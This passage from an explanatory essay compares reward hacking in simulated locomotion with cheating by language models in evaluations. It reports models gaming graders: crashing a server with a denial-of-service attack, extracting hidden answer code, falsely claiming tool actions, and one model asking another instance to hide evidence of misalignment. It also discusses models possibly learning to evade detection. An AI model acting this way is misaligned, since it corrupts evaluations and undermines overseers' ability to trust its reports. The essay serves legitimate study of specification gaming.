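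One benchmark asks a model to attack a server through a particular security flaw. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the automatic grader accepted this. At least 4.8 percent of the benchmark's logs contained a success due to cheating. As with the cartwheel, the models produced the result the grader checked for without using the skill the test was meant to measure.

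The Center responded by writing the intention into the instructions. Under the new rule, an attempt that causes the specified outcome without exploiting the described flaw will count as a failure. More generally, NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators find and discard such runs where they are rare, and have the scoring system mark them as failures where they are common.

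The choice between these rules can make a large difference. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. The test estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

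| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting these runs as successes fits the optimizer view, which treats the coded grader as the whole task. Counting them as failures enforces the evaluator's intention, but it also gives no credit on tasks the model could have solved honestly, so the result combines the model's ability with its tendency to cheat. Discarding the runs avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

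All of the rules require someone to identify the cheating first. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six runs per task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review them before METR changes a score. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

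A locomotion benchmark could adopt any of these rules. In the earlier example, nine of ten training runs produce a running gait that earns 10,000, and one produces a rolling gait that earns 50,000. The average is 14,000 if the roll counts, 10,000 if researchers discard it and 9,000 if they score it as zero. A rival method that always earns 12,000 loses if the roll counts and wins under the other two rules. Researchers who want a fast return would have reason to choose a different rule from those who want a running robot, but both should choose before they see the results.

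### The cartwheel beside language models

Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind the cartwheel experiment, compared it with problems in language models in his 2025 Interconnects essay on OpenAI's o3. He calls the common problem over-optimization, which happens when an optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. He describes three versions of it, each with its own cause:

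- In simulated control, the environments are brittle and the tasks unrealistic, so a half-cheetah cartwheels.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model of people's preferences supplies the reward, the reward is a poor match for what people want. Language models trained too hard on it repeated random tokens and gibberish.
- In training on tasks with checkable answers, as for o3, the models become very effective but behave strangely. Testers found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

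Lambert's explanation for o3 is a guess that training may have rewarded successful tool use, and that a checker may sometimes have accepted a fake tool call as real. He thought more complex training could mitigate the problem and had seen nothing too alarming so far.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at the proxy, but the proxy differs from the goal. The chapter quotes a definition in which optimizing the proxy first improves performance on the true objective and then worsens it.

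The half-cheetah fits this pattern if the goal is to run fast on its feet. The true reward rises to 10 as it learns to run, then drops to 0.1 when it learns to roll. If the goal is forward speed, the true reward rises from 10 to 50 when it learns to roll, and nothing has been over-optimized. So the term "over-optimized" also applies only relative to a stated goal.

Lambert's comparison is useful because in all three cases the training rewarded something other than what people wanted. The same remedy won't necessarily work for all of them, though. A penalty on the torso's angle stops a half-cheetah from rolling, but nobody has a comparable formula for how helpful an answer is.

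### From odd gaits to misaligned AI

Some people see exploit gaits as a small-scale warning about AI systems that act against human wishes, and the gaits do support one part of that worry. HalfCheetah's reward fits on one line and experts had studied it for years, yet it had a loophole worth tens of thousands of points. Skalse and colleagues cite the cartwheel as evidence that better optimization can suddenly change behaviour. A reward that produced good running under one method may therefore produce something else under a stronger one.

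Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a system exploits a simulator fault, the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, which can occur in any task, including those outside simulation. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. A sufficiently capable system could find and use one.

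Exploit gaits conflict with what the designers wanted, but they don't show that a policy represents anyone's intention or tries to evade it. PETS worked only from states and rewards, so it could have learned exactly the same gait if its designers had wanted a cartwheel all along.

Krakovna and colleagues discuss reward tampering, in which a system changes the stored reward or manipulates the preferences of the people it serves. A half-cheetah can't do this because its policy outputs only six torques, none of which can edit the reward function.

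Researchers can tell a language model what they intend and vary that intention. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes possible exploits to models and then adds different instructions. One version asks the model to exploit whenever it can, because this will help test the training environments. Another calls the exploits undesirable and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The same exploit is specification gaming only in the second version, because the first asks for it. If a model exploits less often when told not to, its behaviour depends on the stated intention, which no experiment with HalfCheetah's standard inputs could show.

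Other evidence bears more directly on whether language models knowingly break rules. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it in some cybersecurity tasks. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. When asked afterwards, models often described the action as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. But in some runs a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

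Unlike the half-cheetah's cartwheel, these observations are evidence about evasion. They come from particular models and tests, so they don't establish how a future system would behave, but an argument about deceptive AI should start from them and leave out the half-cheetah.

The evidence from language models is mixed on another idea the cartwheel might suggest, that more capable systems cheat more. AISI found no clear relation between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, and thinks training methods have a large effect. NIST cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. That study used versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so the ability to find an exploit may have mattered more than in AISI's tests.

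A newer report, however, claims that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered the claim, which is good news if, as the article's title says, cheating on harmless tests predicts trouble where more is at stake. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because models might have learned to avoid detection. Researchers can see whether a half-cheetah still rolls by watching the whole episode, but they would need to look inside the training process to tell whether these models cheat less or hide it better.
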